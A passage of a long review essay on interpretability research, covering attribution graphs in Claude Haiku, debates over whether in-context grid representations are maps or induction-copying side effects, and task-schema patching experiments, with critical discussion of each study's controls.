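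The researchers also ran broader checks on the 18-layer model. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When they disturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged considerably over further layers. So the graphs are a reasonable guide to which features matter, but are less reliable about long chains of cause and effect.

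### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues' introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku could have first identified the state and then its capital, or it could have memorized a similar sentence.

The graph contains both kinds of route:

- "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which activate "say Austin" features.
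- "Capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which also activate "say Austin".
- "Texas" and "say a capital" also promote the answer directly.
- "Dallas" features have direct links to "Austin" features, which bypass Texas altogether.

The results of the interventions were mostly consistent with this account. When the researchers suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" and "say Austin" features weakened while "say a capital" barely changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

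The researchers then traced a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas. Its graph had the same shape, with "California" and "say Sacramento" in the corresponding places. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the "California" features from the Oakland prompt, Haiku output "Sacramento". Other swaps also worked, but the new features had to be activated more strongly when they did not stand for a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the circuit.

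This is good evidence that Haiku used Texas as an intermediate step, and researchers using other methods have also found such steps for some two-step questions. The swap also resembles changing the filler of a slot, since the prompt still says Dallas and only the state changes. Swapping in something other than a state took a stronger push, which could mean that the slot restricts its fillers, as slots in Minsky's frames do, or only that some features write to the residual stream more strongly than others.

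Haiku could also produce these results without a template. It could have memorized that Dallas is in Texas, that Oakland is in California, and what the capital of each state is. Chaining two of these facts would give the same graphs and the same results from the swap. The two graphs share their "capital" features, but the links from "Texas" to "Austin" and from "California" to "Sacramento" join different features. The graphs look like one structure because a person drew them in the same layout. The swaps all used places that Haiku already knew, so a test with new content would help to decide between the explanations. For example, researchers could describe an invented country in the prompt, with its cities, regions and capitals, and check whether the same features and heads handle it.

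### One circuit in three languages

The evidence for reuse is stronger when the same features work with different contents. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku three prompts that asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each graph, features for the idea of an opposite combined with features for smallness to activate features for largeness, and separate features for the language determined the output word.

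Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers called multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 of them appeared in all three pruned graphs, so the computations overlapped but were not identical.

The researchers could change each of three parts separately:

- They replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, and Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the right language each time.
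- They replaced the smallness features with features for "hot", again from an English prompt, and Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
- They replaced the language features, and the answer came out in the new language.

This looks much more like a template with slots. Features taken from an English sentence also worked in a Chinese one, which a separate memory for each language could not explain. However, to make the synonym swap work, the researchers had to inject the synonym features at an unnatural six times their normal strength, and the output began to change at about four times. The words used to fill the slots were also common ones whose opposites would have appeared many times in Haiku's training data, so the circuit could be a memorized list of opposites that all three languages share.

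To see how common such sharing is, the researchers compared the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations. The overlap was small in the first and last layers and larger in the middle ones. It was also larger in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese, which do not share an alphabet. English still has a special status, in that the shared "say large" features often have stronger direct links to English words than to words in other languages.

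### Adding 6 and 9 in an astronomy table

Haiku's features for addition turn up in even more varied texts. To calculate 36 + 59, Haiku uses parallel paths, one of which estimates the rough size of the sum, with features for "near 92", while another finds the last digit. The second path depends on a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Together the paths give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as though it had kept the rough size and added 9 to 9. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 in the same way would have given 92.

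The 6-and-9 feature was also active in texts that contained no explicit sum. One was a table of astronomical measurements. An observation began at minute 6, and since earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, Haiku predicted that this one would end at minute 45. Another was an academic citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Given the journal's founding year, volume 36 should have come out 36 years after 1959, in 1995. The graph for the citation contained five features from the simple sums, along with features for when the journal began. When the researchers replaced the 6-and-9 feature with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

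That is the right last digit for 9 + 9, so Haiku was using the feature to work out the year. Few results in the two papers show reuse as clearly, because a citation looks nothing like "36+59=".

The 6-and-9 feature that Haiku reuses here, though, is closer to an entry in an addition table than to a schema, because its contents are fixed. The schema would be a more general structure with open places for two numbers and their sum. To use it on a citation, Haiku would have to bind the volume number to the place for one of the numbers being added, and a year that the text does not mention to the place for the other. Lindsey and colleagues say that Haiku must first recognize that addition is appropriate and work out what to add, but they leave how it does so to future work, so the binding remains unexplained.

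### How often a graph was informative

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their examples as success cases, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The paper's examples therefore come from the prompts on which Haiku's computation was easiest to follow, which might well be those on which it looks most like a neat graph.

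Most of the case studies, except the one on rhyming, also rest on a handful of prompts. When Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it began the second line. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" as planned endings. Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time, often changing the rest of the line to suit. The planned ending is quite like a slot, since it occupies a particular place, can be swapped, and affects the words before it. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Haiku does not always plan or because the transcoder missed them.

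A graph can be uninformative for several reasons. Some of its nodes may be error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no explanation themselves. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a garbled request for malware, almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, and they could trace the refusal no further. The graphs also include only active features, although inactive ones can matter too. In conversations with a user, features for "can't answer" are on by default in Haiku, and features for a familiar name such as Michael Jordan switch them off. A standard graph of the answer "basketball" would not show this suppression.

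The choice of transcoder can also change the graph's structure. On a prompt whose answer was Denmark, by analogy with Croatia and its capital, a transcoder that worked layer by layer produced a chain of seven steps through features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but its structure is wrong if the original model really goes through the longer chain. Graphs can also be built from other nodes, including the model's own neurons, so the same answer can have more than one graph.

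### Why attention goes where it does

For the question of schemas, the most serious omission comes from freezing the attention patterns. The graphs show the information that attention heads carry from one position to another, but not why a head attends to a particular position.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" in the text, which is correct but doesn't explain how Haiku picked that word from all the others. They had the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph links the letter B in the list to the answer B, but doesn't show how Haiku knew that 1945 was correct. They describe the graphs in such cases as essentially useless.

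Filling a slot usually means retrieving the right content from elsewhere in the text, and in a transformer only the attention heads can do that. With attention frozen, we can see that John's lasagna reached the answer, but not whether the model selected it because John ordered it or because it was the only food in the story. The same limit affects the multilingual example, because the step from "opposite" to "large" works partly by changing where heads attend, and the original graphs could not trace that change.

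In July 2025 the same group published a way to fill the gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the fact that a head's attention score depends on two vectors, one at the position that is looking (the query) and one at the position it might look at (the key). If each vector is a sum of features, then apart from some bias and error terms, the score is a sum over pairs:

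$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_j$$

Here $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual stream at the two positions, $v_i$ and $u_j$ are the directions of the features there, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are their activations. $W_{QK}$ is the matrix the head uses to score how strongly one position attends to another. The largest terms show which pairs of features contributed most to that score. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributed to each link in the graph, to find which heads to examine.

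On the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had already marked the first "Sally" as the name of an aunt. When Kamath and colleagues weakened that mark in the part of the heads that determines where they attend, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts. Unlike a basic induction circuit, Haiku's circuit also matches on a category, which makes it slightly more like a slot that accepts a certain type of filler. On the multiple-choice question, heads attended to a feature for correct answers, and moving that feature to another option changed Haiku's choice.

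Kamath and colleagues' most interesting result for schemas came from yes-or-no questions. When asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku seemed to check the match through its attention heads rather than recall the colour and then compare it. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another set did so when it did not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' input changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads appeared to distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. A single mechanism that can compare either fruits and colours or numbers in a sum has something like open places. They call this conclusion preliminary, and do not yet know what kinds of property the heads can check.

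The extension replaces the transcoders with sparse autoencoders, so the links that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. It explains why a position received a high score, but a head's attention also depends on the scores of competing positions, and someone still has to look through the alternatives by hand. Kamath and colleagues list entity binding, or how a model keeps track of which property belongs to which thing, among the applications they would like to try next.

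Other groups have worked on the same gap. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the features that one part of a model writes into a token and that later cause a head to attend to it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, train a sparse replacement for the attention layers, which does for attention roughly what a transcoder does for an MLP layer. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combines such sparse attention units with transcoders in a "complete replacement model". Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, that include attention units as an extra type of node.

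The work closest to slots is *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), which splits the query-key space into interpretable parts and finds some that encode binding. None of this work has replaced the original approach. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes circuit tracing as a method that keeps the model's own attention and suits the study of single prompts.

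### From a graph to a schema

Ameisen and colleagues write that an ideal circuit would have parts and links that are valid everywhere, but that their own work "falls short by only offering a locally valid attribution graph".

The researchers also tried to find links that hold for every prompt. The transcoder's weights between features are fixed, so they might serve as a general wiring diagram. For addition, most of the links made sense once the researchers restricted the diagram to features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 sums. Elsewhere the diagram was mostly unreadable, because millions of features share the residual stream and many pairs have large weights between them even though they are never active together.

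Graphs from different prompts are also hard to compare. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because the transcoder had split "say 'during'" into many narrower features. Two prompts could therefore use the same mechanism but share few features, so Lindsey and colleagues regard the reuse they found as a lower bound. Grouping features by hand avoids this problem, but it can also make two graphs look more alike than they are. Some later researchers have instead pooled graphs from many prompts.

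Despite these limits, some researchers now cite the work as evidence for schemas. In *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that recent research "demonstrated that LLMs possess schema-like structures that shape their performance". Two sentences later, they repeat the claim but replace "demonstrated" with "suggested". Both times, they cite only *Circuit Tracing*. They define a schema in an LLM as an internal "graph-like framework" that captures how the model's knowledge is activated and organized.

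*Circuit Tracing* never uses the word "schema" and does not measure whether a particular structure makes a model better at a task. One can argue that the shared antonym features and the addition features are schema-like, and the evidence that they are reused gives that argument some support, but it is Yang and colleagues' argument and does not appear in the paper they cite. Each graph in *Circuit Tracing* is a researcher's diagram of a single computation, whereas Yang and colleagues describe a framework that the model carries from one task to the next.

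## A grid of words: does the model build a map or copy pairs?

Other researchers look for graphs in the geometry of a model's representations. In their best-known example, a model seems to build a map of its prompt, which is a long list of words that follows a hidden layout, such as a grid. As the list gets longer, the model gets better at continuing it, and its internal vectors for the words come to lie in the same layout. This layout exists only in the prompt, unlike the maps of real places that models learn in training. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether the model uses the map or whether the map is a side effect of copying pairs of words.

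### Random walks on a grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as *apple*, *bird*, *sand* and *math*, at random on a 4 × 4 grid. They then took a random walk on the grid, moving one square up, down, left or right at each step, and listed the words they landed on. This list was the whole prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers. Any neighbour of the last word is a correct next word, so they scored the model by the total probability it gave to those neighbours. Guessing at random among the 16 words would score about 0.19. In a later replication, Llama reached about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 words.

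To see how the model represented the words, the researchers averaged its residual stream vectors for each word over the most recent 50 tokens. They plotted the averages in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. After enough text, the averages for the 16 words formed a recognizable grid in the deeper layers, with each word close to its neighbours. A ring and a hexagonal lattice also appeared when the words were arranged that way. In the ring experiment, *apple* and *orange* were close together in layer 6, as one would expect of two fruits, but almost opposite each other in layer 26, as they were on the ring.

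A stronger pattern learned in training can coexist with the new layout. When the researchers shuffled the days of the week around a ring, the first two principal components still showed the usual order of the days, while the third and fourth showed the new order. The model's predictions nevertheless came to follow the new order.

### Dirichlet energy, and what it was supposed to show

Park and colleagues measured how well the vectors matched the layout with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

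$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is therefore the sum of the squared distances between neighbours, so it is low when neighbours lie close together. It would also be zero if all the words had the same vector, which would be useless as a map. The researchers could rule that out because the words stayed clearly separate in their plots.

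The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They concluded from this that the reorganization "allows the model to perform well on our in-context graph tracing task". The timing is weak evidence for this claim, because more text could improve the geometry and the predictions independently.

They did consider whether the model might simply be remembering what it had seen. They calculated how accuracy would rise if the model were right whenever the relevant word had already appeared once in the prompt. With $n$ words, the probability of that after $l$ tokens is

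$$p = 1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

For 50 words, this is already 87% after 100 tokens. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then sped up, which did not fit this curve or a similar one that required two appearances. But both curves assume that the model uses a word perfectly as soon as it has appeared often enough. If a model copied more confidently as examples accumulated, its accuracy would also rise more slowly. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which repeats the task on smaller models, includes similar curves and uses them only to mark when copying becomes possible.

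Their best evidence is an experiment in the appendix, which they describe as preliminary. They took the vector for the current word and changed its first two principal components to match those of another word, as if moving it to a different square. If the model uses those components as coordinates, it should predict a neighbour of the new square. On the grid, its top prediction was one of these neighbours 57% of the time, or 68% when they changed three components, compared with 17% when they changed nothing.

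So the directions that show the grid affect the output. But they also help distinguish one word from another, so changing them might make the model treat *apple* as *sand* and copy what followed *sand* earlier, without using a map.

### Copying pairs

In March 2026, Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argued that the model needs no map for this task. An induction circuit is enough, and it works in two steps:

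1. A previous-token head copies information from each word to the next one. If the walk contains "apple bird", the vector at *bird* now carries a mark that the word before it was *apple*.
2. When *apple* comes up again, an induction head looks for positions with that mark, finds *bird*, and raises its probability as the next word.

Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so every word the circuit copies is a correct answer. The grid has 24 links, which the walk can cross in either direction, making 48 ordered pairs. A walk of 1,400 words contains each pair about 29 times on average, so the circuit has many examples to copy.

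To test this explanation, Arditi ranked Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads by how strongly they behaved like each of the two types on repeated random text, then ablated (switched off) the top ones.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | still there |
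| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | lost |

Ablating only a few heads also lowered accuracy, to about 0.60 without the top four induction heads and below 0.60 without the top two previous-token heads. Ablating previous-token heads stopped the model from improving as the prompt got longer, whereas ablating induction heads did not.

In the third row of the table, the model had a good grid and still did badly, so a good grid is not enough for the task. The last row fits Arditi's view that previous-token heads produce both the accuracy and the grid. It would also fit an explanation in which induction heads read the grid, because losing the previous-token heads would then destroy both the grid and the predictions. So we can't tell from the ablations whether the grid contributes anything.

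### How copying could draw a grid

Arditi's explanation for the geometry is neighbour mixing. A previous-token head adds information about the previous word to the current one, and in a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, the vector for a word contains the word itself plus a blend of its neighbours:

$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

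Here $e_i$ is the original vector for word $i$ and $N(i)$ is its set of neighbours.

A ring of four words, A, B, C and D, is small enough to work through by hand. Give the words unit vectors at right angles to each other, so that the squared distance between any two of them is 2 and nothing in the vectors indicates a ring. Now add half of each neighbour:

$$A' = A + \tfrac12 B + \tfrac12 D, \qquad B' = B + \tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 C, \qquad C' = C + \tfrac12 B + \tfrac12 D$$

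For the neighbours A and B, the difference is

$$A' - B' = \tfrac12 A - \tfrac12 B - \tfrac12 C + \tfrac12 D$$

and its squared length is 4 × ¼ = 1. For the opposite words A and C, the shared neighbours cancel, which leaves $A - C$, with a squared length of 2 as before. Neighbours have moved closer together and opposites have not. The four points now form an exact square, with sides of length 1 and diagonals of √2, so PCA would draw the ring perfectly. No part of this procedure has any information about the ring as a whole.

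Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each, and a single round of mixing produced a clear 4 × 4 grid. Llama itself also showed signs of mixing. The individual vectors for *math* tended to lie between the averages for *plane* and *math* when the previous word was *plane*, and between those for *egg* and *math* when it was *egg*.

Arditi admits several limits. A real attention head multiplies the previous word's vector by a matrix before adding it, which keeps only part of the information and may transform it considerably. If the head in the ring of four moved everything it copied into completely new directions, the squared distance between neighbours would rise to 3, while that between opposites stayed at 2. Words with the same neighbours would then end up closest together, and the map would be wrong. Neighbour mixing therefore produces the right map only if the copied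 vector still resembles the original to some extent. A real model also has many heads and layers, whereas the toy example has one step.

Arditi's other two limits are that the experiments cover only the 4 × 4 grid, where copying pairs is enough, and that the theory does not explain the timing. Previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt, but the grid becomes clear only after many words.

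### Why the grid appears late

A theory by Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) may help explain the timing. In *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, they studied a simplified transformer in which each word attends to some mixture of earlier copies of itself, its neighbours, all the words, and the first token. Two of the three had worked on the original grid study.

They proved that under certain conditions, the vector for a word settles down as the prompt gets longer. If $u_k$ is the vector at position $k$ and $z$ is the stable vector for the word at that position, then

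$$\lVert u_k - z \rVert \le \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{k}}$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant. The limit on the remaining error falls slowly, and halving it takes four times as much text. Early in the prompt, a word's vector still depends heavily on which neighbours happened to come before it, so this kind of noise could hide the grid even though the mixing has already begun.

The second part of the proof follows the stable vectors from layer to layer. Each layer mixes neighbours again, which weakens patterns that change sharply from one neighbour to the next and preserves those that change gradually across the graph. After enough layers, the gradual patterns dominate, and these form the grid. Most of a word's ordinary meaning is unrelated to its place on the grid, so it fades along with the sharp patterns. On this account, low energy results from repeated mixing. Park and colleagues had suggested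 that the model was in effect searching for a low-energy arrangement, but that would not explain why the energy never falls to zero, as it would if every word had the same vector.

The proof assumes four types of attention pattern, which account for over 70% of attention connections in real models, but does not explain how training produces them. It also gives only an upper limit on the error, so it can't predict how many words the model needs before the grid appears. It does show that a grid appearing late is compatible with a process running from the start.

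### Deleting the grid

How the grid arises and whether the model uses it are separate questions. Previous-token heads might produce the grid as a side effect, and later layers might still use it.

*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) tested this by deleting the grid from the model's residual stream. Using ten runs with the same words in the same places, Ransome found three directions that captured most of the grid. Removing them lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions left it almost unchanged at 89.7%. Switching off the top 32 previous-token heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and removing the grid directions as well reduced it to 20%, close to chance.

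Ransome concludes that the grid is a significant part of how these heads help with the task. This is plausible, but the random directions are a weak control. The residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and three random ones contain almost nothing that distinguishes the 16 words. The grid directions are by construction those along which the words differ most, so deleting them makes the words harder to tell apart, which would harm a copying circuit too. A fairer control would delete directions along which the words differ just as much but in a pattern unrelated to the grid.

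### Asking the model to use its map

If the model has a map, it should be able to answer questions that it couldn't answer by copying pairs. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (February 2026), shortly before Arditi's reply. They used four open models, OLMo-2-13B and three from Google's Gemma 3 family, and first confirmed that in all four, the representations of the words generally came to be arranged like the grid or line in the prompt.

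Their simpler test changed only where the model had to answer. In one condition, the walk was at the start of the model's own reply, so the model could continue it directly. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply, a few formatting tokens later. The models reliably gave a valid word in the first condition but struggled in the second, although the geometry was equally good in both. This is roughly what we would expect if the models were copying pairs, because after the formatting tokens the current token is no longer the last word of the walk.

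The harder test, called adaptive world modelling, followed the walk with examples of a rule. If the rule was "two squares down", each example paired a word with the one two squares below it. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. The walk never moves two squares at once, so it contains no pair to copy.

On the 4 × 4 grid, the models got about 40% right, both for this two-square rule and for "one square down". For the one-square rule, choosing at random among the neighbours seen in the walk would score 33%. A shortcut may account for most of the two-square result. Only eight pairs on the grid fit that rule, and the prompt gave six of them, which use 12 of the 16 words. The remaining four are the word in the question and three others, so a model that picked at random among those three would be right a third of the time without a map.

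Lepori and colleagues also checked whether the rule was the problem. When they gave the models the coordinates of every word in plain text, some models scored above 75%. These models could therefore learn the rule from examples but had trouble applying it to a layout they had picked up from a walk. The vectors for the words also matched the grid less closely in the examples than in the walk. The researchers call the map "largely inert", meaning it can be read from the activations but plays little part in the answer.

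They then tried four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models scored at or near the maximum when given the coordinates. All four models are from 2025, so the result may not hold for current ones.

### Demonstrations that make the map useful

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026) suggests that the map is inert partly because of how Lepori and colleagues set the task. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, including Park, gave models complete worked examples before the real question. Each worked example had its own walk over a grid of fruit names, its own examples of the rule (two squares to the right), and an answer. The fruits were in different places each time, so the model could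 not copy an answer from one grid to another.

Accuracy rose with the number of worked examples, up to 32, in all three main models on all five graph shapes. Altogether, nine models from seven families improved.

The worked examples did not improve the map itself. A probe predicting which words were neighbours did equally well with and without them, and the Dirichlet energy barely changed. But the examples moved the map into different directions in the activations, so a probe trained on prompts with worked examples could not recover it from prompts without them.

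The researchers then erased the directions that held the map and compared the damage with what happened when they erased random directions. They matched the two erasures for how much they changed each vector, which makes this a better control than Ransome's. Erasing the map did more harm when the prompt contained worked examples than when it did not. This is the best evidence so far that a model can use such a map. But the model makes only partial use of it, and Matsutani and colleagues say that other things, such as ruling out candidates, also contributed to the improvement.

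Worked examples helped even when their graphs had a different shape from the one in the question. At least part of what the model carries over is therefore a way of doing the task, which need not include a template for a grid. So the benefit of worked examples does not by itself show that the model uses a schema, with the grid as the template and the fruits as fillers that change from one example to the next.

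### A grid and a ring in one prompt

In May 2026, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues tried to settle the dispute in *Belief or Circuitry?* They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that switched between walks on a 4 × 4 grid and walks on a ring of 16 words, in segments of 100 tokens. They conclude that the model both copies pairs and infers the structure of the graph. That may be true, but most of their evidence that it infers the structure has another explanation.

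They found that the model took longer to learn the grid when more of the prompt came from the ring. They argue that copying can't explain this, because a copying circuit has no information about competition between graphs. But a prompt with more of the ring has less of the grid, so a copying circuit would have fewer grid pairs to copy and would also take longer to learn them.

They measured how well the vectors match the graph by dividing the Dirichlet energy by the vectors' overall spread, so lower values mean a better match. They report that this measure rose from 0.785 in short prompts to 0.828 ± 0.076 at 1,400 tokens, and say that the geometry and the predictions "move together". But the rise means a slightly worse match, and it is smaller than the stated uncertainty. Unrelated random vectors on a ring of 16 words would score about 1.07, so neighbours seem to be somewhat closer than chance,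 but there is no evidence here that longer prompts bring them closer.

When the grid and ring shared the same 16 words in equal proportions, PCA showed both graphs, in separate directions at right angles. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying local transitions would have produced a single blend. The right angles are weak evidence, since principal components are always at right angles. More importantly, neighbour mixing can also leave both graphs visible in at least some cases.

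Take 15 words, numbered 0 to 14, with unit vectors at right angles. One ring joins each word to the next number, and another joins each word to the one four places on (0, 4, 8, 12, 1 and so on). If half of the text comes from each ring, neighbour mixing adds a quarter of each of a word's four neighbours. Now consider a pattern that rises and falls $k$ times on the way round the first ring. Mixing multiplies it by

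$$1 + \tfrac12\cos(24^\circ k) + \tfrac12\cos(96^\circ k)$$

Apart from the constant pattern, which PCA removes, this factor is largest for $k = 1$ and $k = 4$, at about 1.40 each. The $k = 1$ pattern arranges the words in a circle in the order of the first ring, and the $k = 4$ pattern does the same for the second ring. If one ring supplies slightly more of the text, PCA will show that ring in the first two components and the other ring in the next two.

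So one round of blind mixing can produce two separate maps at right angles. The actual graphs, a grid and a ring, are less symmetrical than this pair, so mixing may not reproduce their plots. Until someone runs the mixing step on those graphs to check, the plots can't rule out copying.

**Patching.** The group made 200 pairs of prompts, with one prompt from each graph and both ending in the same word. They copied the residual stream at the final position from one run into the other and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the word's neighbours in the source prompt's graph. A score of 0 means no movement, and 1 means complete transfer. The score was 0.598 at layer 16, 0.860 at layer 26 and 0.987 at layer 30. The score at layer 30 is to be expected, because by that point in a 32-layer model the vector at the final position largely contains the model's prediction, so copying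 it copies the prediction, whatever produced it.

To rule out copying, they separately tested held-out edges, meaning links to the final word that never appeared in the prompt receiving the patch. Patching favoured these neighbours too in late layers, with a score that rose from −2.814 at layer 16 to 0.492 at layer 26 and 2.000 at layer 30. But the held-out edges were missing only from the receiving prompt, and the patch came from the other one. A walk of 1,400 words on a 4 × 4 grid crosses each link about 58 times, counting both directions. An induction circuit could easily have copied those neighbours in the run that supplied the patch, and the patch would then have carried them across. To rule this out, the edges would need to be missing from both prompts.

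They also steered the model by subtracting the average vector for ring prompts from the average for grid prompts, then adding five times the difference to the activations on new ring prompts. This recovered 0.449 of the gap between the model's preferences on the two kinds of prompt. A random vector of the same size recovered 0.019, and a vector calculated from shuffled labels recovered −0.006, so the direction carries information about which graph the text came from.

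It is less clear that this information is a map. On a ring prompt the model starts with a preference for ring neighbours, and full recovery would mean an equivalent preference for grid neighbours. If the two preferences are about equally strong, cancelling the first would score 0.5. The observed 0.449 could therefore come from a vector that weakens the preference for ring neighbours without adding one for grid neighbours. Consistent with this, the researchers note that held-out edges were much harder to steer.

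### Links that the prompt never showed

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) has a better version of the held-out test. Each square of a hidden 4 × 4 grid stands for four words, and whenever the walk lands on a square, it outputs one of the four at random. The researchers could therefore leave out certain pairs of words from neighbouring squares completely, while other words from the same squares still followed each other.

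The model learned to favour words from neighbouring squares. For ordinary transitions in this task, the path of the model's activity from word to word became straighter as the prompt got longer. The path also straightened when a pair that the prompt had left out appeared for the first time. A circuit that only repeats pairs it has seen would not be expected to process a new pair like an ordinary transition.

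*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that an induction circuit can match contexts softly, giving some weight to similar contexts as well as identical ones. Two words that stand for the same square have the same neighbours, so neighbour mixing should make their vectors more alike. An induction head that matches softly could then respond to one word by copying what had followed the other. If so, the map and copying explanations are both partly right, because previous-token heads would create the geometry and the copying would depend on it. Nobody has yet tested this combination on the grid task.

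The two sides also disagree about what the model stores. A map would give each item a location, so the model could read a multi-step relationship directly from two locations. With a collection of links, the model would have to chain them together when asked. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (October 2026) tests this by combining internal activity from two prompts so that the map and the links predict different answers. The models' answers generally matched those predicted by chaining links. So for multi-step questions, these models seem to rely mainly on a graph of the relationships they have seen, and to work out the rest when asked.

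## Templates and slots inside language models

The grid experiments were about how a model represents the links between particular words. A template has to work even when all the words change, so a model that has one should represent the form of a task separately from its contents. Researchers have tested this by trying to change one without the other.

### Moving a task between prompts

Early evidence for such a separation came from task vectors. In 2023, Hendel, Geva and Globerson gave a model several examples of a task and copied its activity at the end of the prompt into a prompt with no examples. The model then did the same task. In 2024, Todd and colleagues built a similar vector from the outputs of a small set of attention heads and called it a function vector. A function vector for antonyms makes a model give the opposites of words that were not among the examples, so it is more general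 than a list of pairs, but it could be a single instruction with no slots.

In *Task Schema and Binding* (December 2025), Chaeha Kim looked for separate places in the model for "task schema", the model's recognition of the type of task (such as matching names to sports), and "binding", a particular pairing (such as Tim with basketball). A task schema in this sense need not have slots, so it is less than a schema in psychology.

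Kim ran the main test on eight transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. Each prompt gave four names with a sport for each, then a name for the model to complete. Kim replaced the output of late MLP layers at the last position with output from a different prompt, which contained either the same type of task or another type. The score $P$ was the total probability of a list of words from the category (for food, 50 words such as "pizza" and "sushi"). The result is the share of the examples' effect that survives the patch:

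$$\text{preserved} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{baseline}}}{P_{\text{examples}} - P_{\text{baseline}}} \times 100\%$$

On average, patches from the same type of task preserved 113.8% of the effect, while patches from a different type preserved 0.9%. Individual models ranged from 89% to 149% for the same type and from −5% to 9% for a different type.

The preserved effect can exceed 100% because it is the gain from the patch divided by the gain from the examples, and the patch can produce the larger gain. Suppose sports words have a total probability of 10% at baseline and 60% with the examples, a gain of 50 points. If a patch brings them to 67%, the gain is 57 points and the preserved effect is 114%. Kim suggests that the other prompt supplies a purer signal of the task.

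The percentage also gets very large when the examples themselves have little effect. When the task was to match letters to numbers, the gap between the two types of patch reached 520% in OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 100 points, so if Kim calculated this from average probabilities, the examples had raised the score by at most 19 points. A higher percentage therefore doesn't mean a model has a stronger task schema.

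### A task or a class of words

A late layer that only made sports words more likely would produce the same scores, because the scores count any sports word, correct or not. Ruling this out would require two tasks with the same class of answers but different relations. For example, a patch from a prompt about countries' largest cities could be applied to a prompt asking for the capital of Australia. The answer should change from Canberra to Sydney if the patch carries the task, and stay Canberra if it only promotes city names.

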